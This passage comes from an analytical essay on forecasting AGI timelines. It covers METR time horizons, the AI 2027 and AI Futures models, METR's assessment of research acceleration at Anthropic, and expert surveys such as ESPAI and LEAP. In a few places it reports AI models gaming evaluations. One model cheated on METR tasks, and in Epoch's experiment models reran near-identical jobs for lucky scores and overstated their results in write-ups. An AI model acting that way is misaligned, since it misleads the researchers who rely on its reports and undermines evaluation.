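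Part of the discrepancy may come from the size of the experiments. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many innovations help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In an example with invented numbers, mixture-of-experts saves 10% at one scale and makes training four times as efficient at another. If so, no single rate converts better algorithms into more operations, and effective compute depends on the scale at which someone measures it. Reasoning models complicate the conversion further because they can get better results by computing for longer when they answer. In a discussion of this problem in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, one participant argues that training compute used to be a good measure of the resources an ability requires but no longer is. Models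 based on the length of the tasks that AI can complete avoid this conversion by measuring performance directly.

The formula's most questionable assumption in 2026 may be that growth is constant. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. Cotra (2026) concludes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has probably crossed this threshold already, based on an assessment of the company by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

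Suppose effective compute grows tenfold in the first year, and the power of ten then rises by 50% each year, so that growth is 32-fold in the second year and 178-fold in the third. A millionfold gap then closes in about 3.4 years, instead of the 6 it would take at a constant tenfold a year. If growth stays at 32-fold from the second year on, the gap closes in about 4.3 years, so even a brief speed-up would matter. But a forecaster who assumes such a speed-up has added a premise about how AI research responds to AI, and that premise needs its own evidence and range of uncertainty.

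## Arguments from measured AI performance

Forecasters can also extrapolate from what AI systems have already done. METR measures an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the system completes half the time. Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially since 2019. Forecasters can extend this trend without estimating how much computing power AGI needs, but they must decide which horizon would count as AGI, or as a step towards it.

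### How METR measures a time horizon

METR gives the same tasks, mostly from software engineering and machine learning, to skilled people and to AI systems. The average time of the people who succeed becomes the length of the task. METR then looks at how often a system succeeds at tasks of different lengths and fits this curve to the results:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h / t)))

P is the probability of success, t is the length of the task, h is the system's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, log₂(h / t) is zero and P is 50%.

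METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. Its 80% horizon was about 1 hour 10 minutes, roughly a tenth as long. These two figures imply a β of about 0.41, and with that value the curve predicts a 40% chance of success at a task that takes a person 24 hours. A company that wants to hand over whole projects will care more about the 80% horizon.

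The estimates are least reliable for long tasks. In the version of the test that produced these figures, described in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated how long the others take. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 is therefore very rough. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives it a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

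A model's measured time horizon can depend heavily on how cheating is scored. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks when METR tested it in June 2026. Its horizon was about 11 hours with cheating counted as failure, 71 hours with those runs excluded, and more than 270 hours with cheating counted as success. METR didn't consider any of the three a robust measurement.

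METR has since added tasks it expects to take people far longer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results as evidence that progress is fast and becoming harder to measure.

### From a horizon to a date

If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant pace, the time until it reaches a target is

time = doubling time × log₂(target / current horizon)

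A full-time employee works about 167 hours a month. A 3-hour time horizon has to double about 5.8 times to reach that length, which takes 23 months if each doubling takes four months, and 41 months if each takes seven.

A four-month doubling time gives 15 months when starting from Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon, and 5 to 20 months across that horizon's confidence interval. A forecaster who wants 80% reliability has to start from a horizon of 1 hour 10 minutes, which gives 29 months if it doubles equally fast.

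The doubling time depends on which models METR includes and which tasks it gives them. In January 2026 METR replaced some tasks and added others, with these results:

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | From 3 to 167 hours at the newer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 37 months |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 25 months |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 months |

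The first row hardly changed because METR kept the old scores for the earliest models. But progress since 2023 looks considerably faster on the new tasks, even though most of the models are the same. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

Cotra used such an extrapolation in January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised the forecast to 24 hours because the recent trend might be faster, but by March thought that forecast was much too conservative.

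The recent fast growth in time horizons may not last. A post titled *METR Time Horizons* estimates this growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027. This is because companies could increase spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, very quickly while it was a small part of their computing budget, but not once it became a large part.

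Some of the past growth in time horizons may also come from the way METR converts difficulty into hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling in length adds the same amount of difficulty. Tasks that take people half an hour were hardly more difficult for AI systems than tasks that take two minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. On METR's new tasks, GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of an hour in early 2025. Much of the growth between them was in the easy range below 30 minutes, so a trend that includes it may overestimate how fast horizons grow on longer tasks.

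### The curve behind AI 2027

A time horizon of 167 hours is not AGI, and it is unclear what horizon would be. A system that matched people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. Forecasters who want a date for AGI must therefore treat some finite horizon as close enough to AGI, or assume that growth becomes faster than exponential.

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. One of the calculations behind the scenario extended METR's trend in the length of tasks AI can complete to estimate when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. It gave a large weight to a curve on which each doubling of task length takes 10% less time than the one before.

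The blogger titotal (2025) objected, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, that this curve largely determined the answer. If the first doubling takes D months, the next takes 0.9D, the one after that 0.81D, and so on. The sum of this infinite series is only 10D. If D is 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, wherever it starts. The months needed to reach a horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours, show how much difference this makes:

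| Horizon today | Constant doubling time of 4.5 months | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 49 months | 31 months |
| 1 minute | 76 months | 37 months |
| 1 second | 103 months | 41 months |

With a constant doubling time, learning that today's best system could manage only one-second tasks would add more than four years to the forecast date. On the other curve, it would add ten months. A forecast that changes so little with the measurement isn't really derived from it. titotal also complained that the forecast included little evidence for the curve and that the curve fitted the historical data poorly.

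Eli Lifland, a co-author, accepted several of the criticisms and revised the model, but still thought growth would probably become faster than exponential. Someone who can manage a one-month project needs to learn little more to manage a two-month one, whereas going from one-day tasks to two-day tasks may take new skills. This is a good reason to expect the curve to bend upwards eventually, but it doesn't show that the bend has started or that 10% is the right figure. Lifland's own median for the superhuman coder was 2030, later than the revised model's December 2028, to allow for unnoticed mistakes. In August 2026 Lifland thought 2030 looked closer to the truth.

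### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project published a new model in December 2025. Its main early milestone is the Automated Coder, which arrives when an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

In this model, the forecaster first chooses the 80% horizon that an Automated Coder would need. The model then uses the relation between horizons and effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) to calculate how much effective compute that horizon requires, and simulates when developers will have it.

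The simulation contains a feedback loop. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more coding tasks, which lets researchers run more experiments and find better algorithms sooner. Effective compute then grows even faster. Later, AI also takes over choosing which experiments are worth running, a skill called "research taste". Getting from an Automated Coder to AGI depends heavily on how quickly AI acquires this skill.

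In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030. Both shortened their estimate of the current doubling time of AI time horizons from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5, because they had switched to METR's new tasks, which showed faster growth, and the latest models had kept up that pace. Kokotajlo also reduced the time horizon required for the Automated Coder from three years to one, "due to the impressiveness of Opus 4.6".

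The simple formula shows roughly how much each change matters. Going from Opus 4.6's 1 hour 10 minutes to a working year takes about 10.7 doublings. At 4 months per doubling instead of 5.5, that takes 16 months less. Requiring one year instead of three removes another 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the new pace. Being impressed by a new model is the kind of reaction that makes people distrust survey answers, but here readers can see roughly how much it changed the date and can restore the three-year requirement.

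Even with both changes, the formula gives a date in the second half of 2029, more than a year after Kokotajlo's median. The rest of the difference has to come from other parts of the forecast, such as the feedback from AI to AI research and the possibility that horizons grow faster than exponentially. Kokotajlo and colleagues also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who expected automation even sooner.

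### Productivity and revenue

By August the forecasters had become less satisfied with time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does, and that people disagree strongly about how far the trend will accelerate. The update therefore added two other ways to estimate the effective compute an Automated Coder needs.

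The one they trust most uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they extrapolate the uplift minus 1:

time = doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1) / (current uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a target of 20 and a doubling time of five months. Reaching the target would take about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. The target is easier to justify than a horizon of one or three years, because a company that no longer needs its human engineers must be getting very large gains from AI.

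The current uplift is much harder to establish. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's staff put it at about 4. A METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. With the other two estimates unchanged, an uplift of 4 today gives 13 months, and an uplift of 1.04 gives 44 months.

The higher figure comes from a survey, which makes it less reliable. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because the sample was small, the options were coarse, the framing was questionable, and earlier research had shown that people answer such questions inaccurately. The forecasters also suspected that Anthropic's staff overestimated the uplift, but pointed out that a constant bias would not change the trend.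 However, the bias may increase if staff become more inclined to exaggerate as excitement about AI grows.

The other new method uses the leading AI company's revenue, which has risen about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many test scores. The forecasters extend this trend to the revenue they would expect from a company with an Automated Coder. Revenue is easy to measure, and customers have a reason to pay only for AI that helps them. But revenue also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers.

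Revenue growth is also hard to interpret. The writer Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of frontier companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it rose, even without a change in either company's pace.

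Adding the two methods moved the forecasts only slightly earlier. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date for the Automated Coder, and became somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Kokotajlo had guessed the inputs to all three. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing their inputs, but acknowledged they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

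The feedback loop had also fallen short of the group's expectations. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that overall progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and they later raised the estimate to about 75%. A critic writing for Second Thoughts pointed out that uplift, by the group's own estimate, was only 17% of what the scenario predicted, and that much of the 65% came from benchmark scores and data centres. If AI was improving on tests without speeding up researchers much, the model's most important premise was in doubt.

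### Acceleration at Anthropic

In November 2026 that premise received its strongest support so far. METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. That would be about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, which means AI would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's contribution.

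This was a much larger effect than the AI Futures Model had predicted. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. At that point a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. After the METR assessment, all the forecasters thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a milestone close to AGI or somewhat beyond it, would arrive before 2028.

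The forecasters based the new forecast on several calculations. A straight-line extrapolation of research taste gives July or September 2027, and an extrapolation of the uplift that staff report gives mid-2028. The forecasters also ran their existing model and kept only the simulated histories in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. The median date in these histories was February 2027. The median moved later when they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, because histories that met both conditions were accelerating less sharply.

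This last method may be unreliable, because a model that gives a correct observation less than a 4% chance may be wrong. The few simulated histories that match the observation would then be a poor guide to what comes next. Lifland and colleagues considered several explanations for the error but couldn't reach a firm conclusion.

The estimate of 1.9 is also uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than its competitors'. METR is confident, though, that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration.

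A single large jump could account for part of the year's increase in scores on METR's graph. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) suggests that scores jumped when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models and then rose about 1.63 times as fast as before. Both changes raise the average rate of increase for the year, but only the faster growth after the jump is useful for forecasting the next year. dprkay accepts METR's argument that a jump alone can't explain the data.

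METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't settle the matter. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Readers can recalculate what follows from a speed-up of 1.7, but they largely have to trust METR's judgement for the 1.7 itself, and especially for the 80%.

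In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks forecasters were right to move their dates earlier but worries that some are overreacting. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 not far below 50%. When growth is accelerating, a small error in measuring the acceleration can greatly change the forecast date.

### How much faster researchers must be working

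Starting from METR's finding, Cotra argues that if AI has nearly doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. Suppose that better algorithms normally provide 60% of the growth in effective compute (measured on a logarithmic scale) and additional training compute provides the other 40%. If total growth doubles while the contribution of training compute stays the same, algorithms have to contribute 160% of the original growth instead of 60%, so they must improve about 2.7 times as fast.

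Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and AI can't create more of it just by thinking. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so the speed of algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of labour. Making progress 2.7 times as fast then requires 2.7², or about seven, times as much labour. Cotra's own range is four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easiest discoveries sooner, which raises the estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold uplift.

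This match is suggestive, but other assumptions give quite different numbers. If the speed of progress is proportional to labour to the power of 0.7, making progress 2.7 times as fast requires only about four times as much labour, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find.

A tenfold uplift would also require AI to speed up almost all of a researcher's work. If judgements that AI can't speed up originally took a tenth of the researcher's time, the uplift can't exceed tenfold, even if everything else becomes instantaneous. If they took a quarter, the limit is fourfold. So the size of the feedback loop depends on how well AI handles the parts of research that are hardest to test.

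### Inventing methods and choosing ideas

Epoch AI tested one of those parts in October 2026. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe how two models had to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published and that neither model had seen. The human method teaches a model from its own earlier mistakes. Each model got 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access, and had to come up with ideas, program them, run the experiments and interpret the results.

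Claude Fable 5 found no method that helped. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but its method slowed training down. Adjusting for the slowdown reduced the figure to 15%, and Sol seemed to have achieved this by copying older techniques. Both models repeated nearly identical runs to get a better score by chance, and both overstated the results in their write-ups. Researchers therefore had to check everything, which takes up some of the time that AI is meant to save.

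The training data of two newer models probably included the human method, but neither model matched it. GPT-6 Astra did best, partially reconstructing the method. Fable 5.1 tried to build it but stopped after several failed experiments. This suggests that models had trouble both finding a good idea and carrying it out.

The test is relevant to the premise that AI will soon replace human research taste, which matters more for a Superhuman AI Researcher than for an Automated Coder. The result is evidence against fully automated research in October 2026, but it comes from only one task, and Owen and Bye think models would have done far worse a year earlier. It is also compatible with METR's finding at Anthropic, because AI can speed up research a good deal by programming and running experiments that people have chosen.

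Agents do better when they have a clear target. The AI company Prime Intellect gives them a small language model and asks them to reach a fixed level of accuracy in as few training steps as possible. A better method than the starting one is known to exist, and the winning improvements come from adjusting the algorithm that updates the model's parameters. An agent can try thousands of such adjustments and keep whatever reduces the number of steps, but nobody has a comparable measure of whether a research question is worth asking.

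METR found a similar contrast when it added more open-ended tasks in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the new AI evaluations that models designed to be useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet performance on tasks with checkable answers continued to improve exponentially.

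### From tests to dependable work

A time horizon also depends on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks, and two or three times shorter on typical internal tasks at AI companies. A 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks would then correspond to 240 hours on the easily checked tasks and four to six hours on the internal ones. If horizons double every four months, growing from the shorter to the longer would take about two years, so forecasters can get very different dates from the same model by choosing different tasks.

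Passing a test doesn't guarantee that an AI can do useful work. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that software maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench, a widely used programming test, because the code was poor or broke conventions. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, although two had the highest scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index.

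Inconsistency may be part of the problem. If a system gets each step of a job right 96% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes five steps without error about 82% of the time (0.96⁵) and twenty steps about 44% of the time. A high average score on single questions therefore doesn't make a system dependable enough to replace people, unless it can also detect and correct its own mistakes.

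METR's 50% horizon doesn't measure how consistent a model is. A model that succeeds at half of all 12-hour tasks might always complete the same half and never the rest, or it might have an even chance at each task. In the first case, a company could learn which tasks to give the model. In the second, it could run the model several times on each task and keep a good result, if someone could recognise it.

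## Surveys that ask for reasons and premises

Several inputs to the AI Futures Model are its forecasters' own guesses. A survey can ask many more experts questions of that kind, such as how far AI has come, what is holding it back, or what would follow if it passed some test. The answers are still opinions, but readers learn which premises an expert's predicted date depends on, and so what evidence ought to change it.

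### How far a field has come

In 2012 Robin Hanson, an economist who had earlier spent eight years in AI research, tried a very simple version. As Hanson recounts in *AI Progress Estimate*, people with about twenty years in an area of AI estimated how much of the distance to human-level ability the area had covered in that time, and whether progress was speeding up. If an area has covered a fraction f of the distance in T years and keeps the same pace, then

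years left = T / f − T

If a field has come 10% of the way to human-level AI in twenty years, the rest would take another 180 years at the same pace, or another 380 if it has come only 5%. Hanson's own estimate was 5–10%, at least for work involving probability, and some colleagues at a conference roughly agreed. He concluded that human-level AI was probably "at least a century" away, and perhaps many centuries.

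Hanson kept asking until 2017 and collected answers from about fifteen people. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) lists 5% for analogical reasoning, 20% for natural language processing and less than 1% for robotic grasping. In constraint satisfaction, which includes timetabling, machines had already passed human level twenty years earlier. Hanson wanted people to judge each area as researchers had understood it at the start of the period, because anyone who redraws the boundaries afterwards can pick the parts where AI has done well.

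These answers didn't fit the dates researchers gave in other surveys. Grace (2015) pointed out in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* that researchers expected human-level AI in thirty or forty years, even though most areas had apparently covered only 5% or 10% of the distance to it in the previous twenty years, with little sign of acceleration.

Grace suggested that people who are asked for a date may take the "inside view", thinking about the project itself and underestimating how long it will take. A question about past progress encourages the "outside view", which relies on the record so far. If this were the whole explanation, Hanson's estimate of centuries would be the better forecast. But Grace also suspected that Hanson had happened to ask people from areas where progress was slow, or that asking them in conversation had encouraged them to agree with him. Both questions may also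 have been too difficult for either set of answers to mean anything.

AI Impacts then asked a larger group the fraction question in the 2016 round of ESPAI. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* reports a median projection of 2056 from 107 usable answers. When the same survey asked directly for the year with a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the median answer was also 2056. The median projection from Hanson's answers was 2392. So the fraction question doesn't always produce late dates, and the inside view can't be the main reason for the puzzle.

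Part of the difference comes from experience. Hanson had asked only people with twenty years in their area, and the longer the 2016 respondents had worked in theirs, the later the date their answers implied:

| Time in the area | People | Median years from 2020 to human level |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 10 years | 69 | 24 |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 |
| At least 20 years | 8 | 142 |

Eight people is a very small sample, but accelerating progress would produce this pattern even if everyone agreed about the facts. Suppose an area covered 10% of the distance to its goal between 1996 and 2011, and another 10% between 2011 and 2016. Someone who joined in 1996 has seen 20% in twenty years, so they would expect the remaining 80% to take 80 years. Someone who joined in 2011 has seen 10% in five years, so they would expect it to take 40. Newcomers may also be more easily impressed by progress.

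Grace and colleagues report that the median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area for five years, so the projection from that round mostly extends recent progress. It came to 19 years, close to the 24 for HLMI but far below the 93 for full automation of labor (FAOL). For HLMI, Grace's puzzle had disappeared. That is weak support for the date, though, because a researcher excited by ChatGPT could overstate the fraction as easily as name an early year.

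It is also unclear what "the same pace" means when the resources behind progress are growing. If the computing power available to AI researchers grows a thousandfold every twenty years, it will grow by a factor of 10⁵⁷ over the 380 years that follow from a 5% answer. Even Cotra's evolution anchor, the largest of the six, requires only about 10¹⁸ times the computation used to train GPT-3. For the 380-year estimate to hold, either computing power must stop growing long before then, which leaves little reason to expect the old pace to continue, or human-level AI must need an absurd amount of computing power.

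More plausibly, the later percentages take less time. If the distance covered doubles every ten years, an area that has reached 5% gets to 100% in about 43 years, not far from the direct estimates that had puzzled Grace. Grace had similarly suggested that researchers might be used to steady exponential growth and not think of it as acceleration.

The fraction question breaks a date into two premises, the distance covered and the future pace. But "20% of the way" isn't a measurement, and two people who disagree about it have no obvious way to find out who is right. The 2016 answers also show some confusion. A whole field shouldn't reach human level before its parts, but people who named machine learning or deep learning as their area implied that it would get there 32 years after 2020, while people in narrower areas implied 44 years.

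### What researchers think drives progress

ESPAI has also asked about other premises. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked respondents to estimate how much less AI progress there would have been if only half as much of some input had been available over the past decade. The inputs were researchers' effort, cheaper computing, training data, funding and better algorithms. Respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have reduced progress the most, and that halving researchers' effort or algorithmic progress would have reduced it the least.

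This result supports arguments from computing power less than it seems to, because the inputs weren't halved in the same way. For computing, "half" meant that prices had fallen half as far on a logarithmic scale. If prices had really fallen a hundredfold, respondents were to imagine a tenfold fall, which would leave researchers with a tenth of the computing power for the same money, a much bigger loss than losing half their funding. Many respondents also answered exactly 0% or 100%, and the survey team suspected that they had misunderstood the question.

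Respondents also judged the AI Futures Model's most important premise, that AI doing research will speed up progress, including progress in AI. The survey described an argument that this feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. This steady estimate is of little use to a modeller because it doesn't show why respondents doubted the argument. They might have thought that experiments take too long, that ideas become harder to find, or that AI would do research badly, and a modeller would need different evidence to assess each doubt.

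### A panel that writes down its reasons

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asks people to explain their forecasts. Its 339 experts answer a new survey every month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). They include much-cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy researchers. Members of the public and superforecasters also take the surveys. Most of the superforecasters earned that name by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a geopolitical forecasting tournament.

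Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of LEAP's first three surveys, compared with about 16 minutes for ESPAI, and wrote more than 460,000 words of explanation. The average explanation was 92 words, which is long enough to name an obstacle, such as unreliable robots, but too short to set out a threshold, a growth rate and the uncertainty in each. The explanations are more useful for writing better questions. For example, LEAP's organisers have asked panellists to list AI's cognitive limitations in their own words, then used the most common answers to write a forecasting question for the next survey.

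Murphy and colleagues also found that about half (51%) of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the rest came from individual experts' own uncertainty. The disagreement wasn't mainly between professions, since computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers rarely differed significantly as groups.

LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so its organisers can see whether individuals change their minds, whereas ESPAI draws a new sample each time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) presents LEAP's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. This wave repeated a question from the first, nine months earlier, about how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of past technologies. The answer scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture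 at 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer.

### The panel's date for AGI

Wave 8 also included a question about AGI, which the Forecasting Research Institute defined as a commercially available AI system that meets both a performance and a cost requirement. In every primarily non-physical occupation, the system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. A footnote to the results words the definition differently and sets a higher bar than the 90th percentile, requiring a system to beat "top human performance"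 on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100 and, assuming it does, a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The 50% chance of AGI by 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, which a headline like "experts expect AGI by 2050" would leave out. If there is a 20% chance that it doesn't, the overall chance by 2050 is 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. The overall chance is 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, and it passes 50% around 2057. These figures are rough because the institute took the median of each answer separately, but they are closer to what people usually mean by a timeline.

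By that measure, the panel's date is about ten years later than the 2047 that ESPAI's respondents gave for HLMI in 2023. This is odd because LEAP's milestone excludes physical work, allows a machine to cost more than a person and lets it fail at a tenth of the tasks. The panel also answered after two and a half more years of fast progress. Differences between the panels may explain some of the gap, as may LEAP's requirement that the system be on sale. The phrase "every occupation" could also have led panellists to look for the hardest job, as the questions before FAOL probably did.

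In the same wave, the median expert expected AI to reach an 80% success rate on eight-hour software tasks by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. The experts' median date for AGI, if it comes this century, is twenty years after their date for the software tasks. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect a far shorter gap between AI that can take over software engineering and AI that can do nearly everything. Much of their disagreement with the panel must therefore be about how quickly success at software would carry over to other work, and more precise measurements of today's time horizons wouldn't settle it.

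### Forecasting a vote

The exact question in Wave 8 was how likely it is that more than half of LEAP's panellists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The institute uses such votes to get a definite answer it can score forecasts against, since people may well argue about whether AGI has arrived even after it has.

It also means that each forecast is partly about the panel. Suppose someone gives AGI a 70% chance this century and thinks the panel would vote yes 95% of the time if it had arrived and 20% of the time if it hadn't. The chance of a yes vote is then 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 20%, or 72.5%. The difference is small here, but it grows if the forecaster distrusts the panel. A vote in 2050 would also need a new panel, because the institute set up LEAP for three years.

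LEAP's first survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of panellists would then choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario. In the first version of their paper, Murphy and colleagues misreported this forecast of panellists' choices as a "23% chance" that the world would most closely resemble the rapid scenario.

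The blogger Yarrow Bouchard objected that a predicted share of the vote is not a probability. A forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win. titotal, who had also criticised the timeline models behind *AI 2027*, built on this objection by working out what a careful panellist should have answered.

Suppose a panellist gives rapid progress a 20% chance. If it happens, the panellist expects 80% of the panel to say so, and if it doesn't, 10% to choose "rapid" anyway. The average of these two shares, weighted by their probabilities, is 24%. Somebody who thinks rapid progress is impossible, but expects 24% of the panel to choose "rapid" anyway, would give the same answer. The first panellist's best answer also depends on the scoring rule. It is 24% under squared error, which the institute used, but would be 10% under absolute error.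 Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey.

The institute corrected the paper, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The new wording describes the question accurately, but it can't recover the experts' own probabilities. Nobody knows how many people misread the question, though at least one superforecaster admitted doing so. The institute pointed out that its main findings rested on several questions, and titotal agreed that the mistake didn't undermine the whole report. titotal suggested asking people first for their own probability and then, separately, for the panel's likely verdict, so that the first answer shows what they believe and the second can be scored.

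People also read the scenarios very differently. In the slow one, AI does half of all day-long freelance programming jobs and robots load dishwashers. Bouchard thought this scenario was already close to AGI and might make faster progress seem normal. Some panellists told the institute that it had already happened.

### Questions that begin with "if"

A crux is a premise that two people disagree about and that, if settled, would change at least one person's conclusion. Written reasons can help identify cruxes, but people may list reasons that have little effect on their forecasts. A survey team can test a suspected crux by asking for a forecast twice, the second time on the assumption that the premise is true. If two people's second answers are much closer together than their first, the premise accounts for much of their disagreement.

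In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried this with ten superforecasters and eight people experienced in AI forecasting or research. The main question was how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast, meaning that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When both groups assumed that AI would do better than human researchers at open-ended research projects lasting a month, their medians became 20.5% and 18%, so the gap shrank from 12 percentage points to 2.5. Assuming high scores on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take people about a day, made little difference, because many participants already expected those scores by 2027. One participant said that novelty and open-ended planning seemed important for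 speeding up research, and that RE-Bench didn't capture them well.

Asking for dates alone couldn't have produced this result. It suggests that superforecasters were sceptical largely because they doubted that AI would soon manage long, open-ended projects, which is a doubt people can test. It also suggests that a better score on day-long tasks probably wouldn't persuade them. The experts' median hardly moved, so the condition was a crux mainly for the superforecasters. But the groups had only eight and ten people, so one or two changed answers could move a median a long way.

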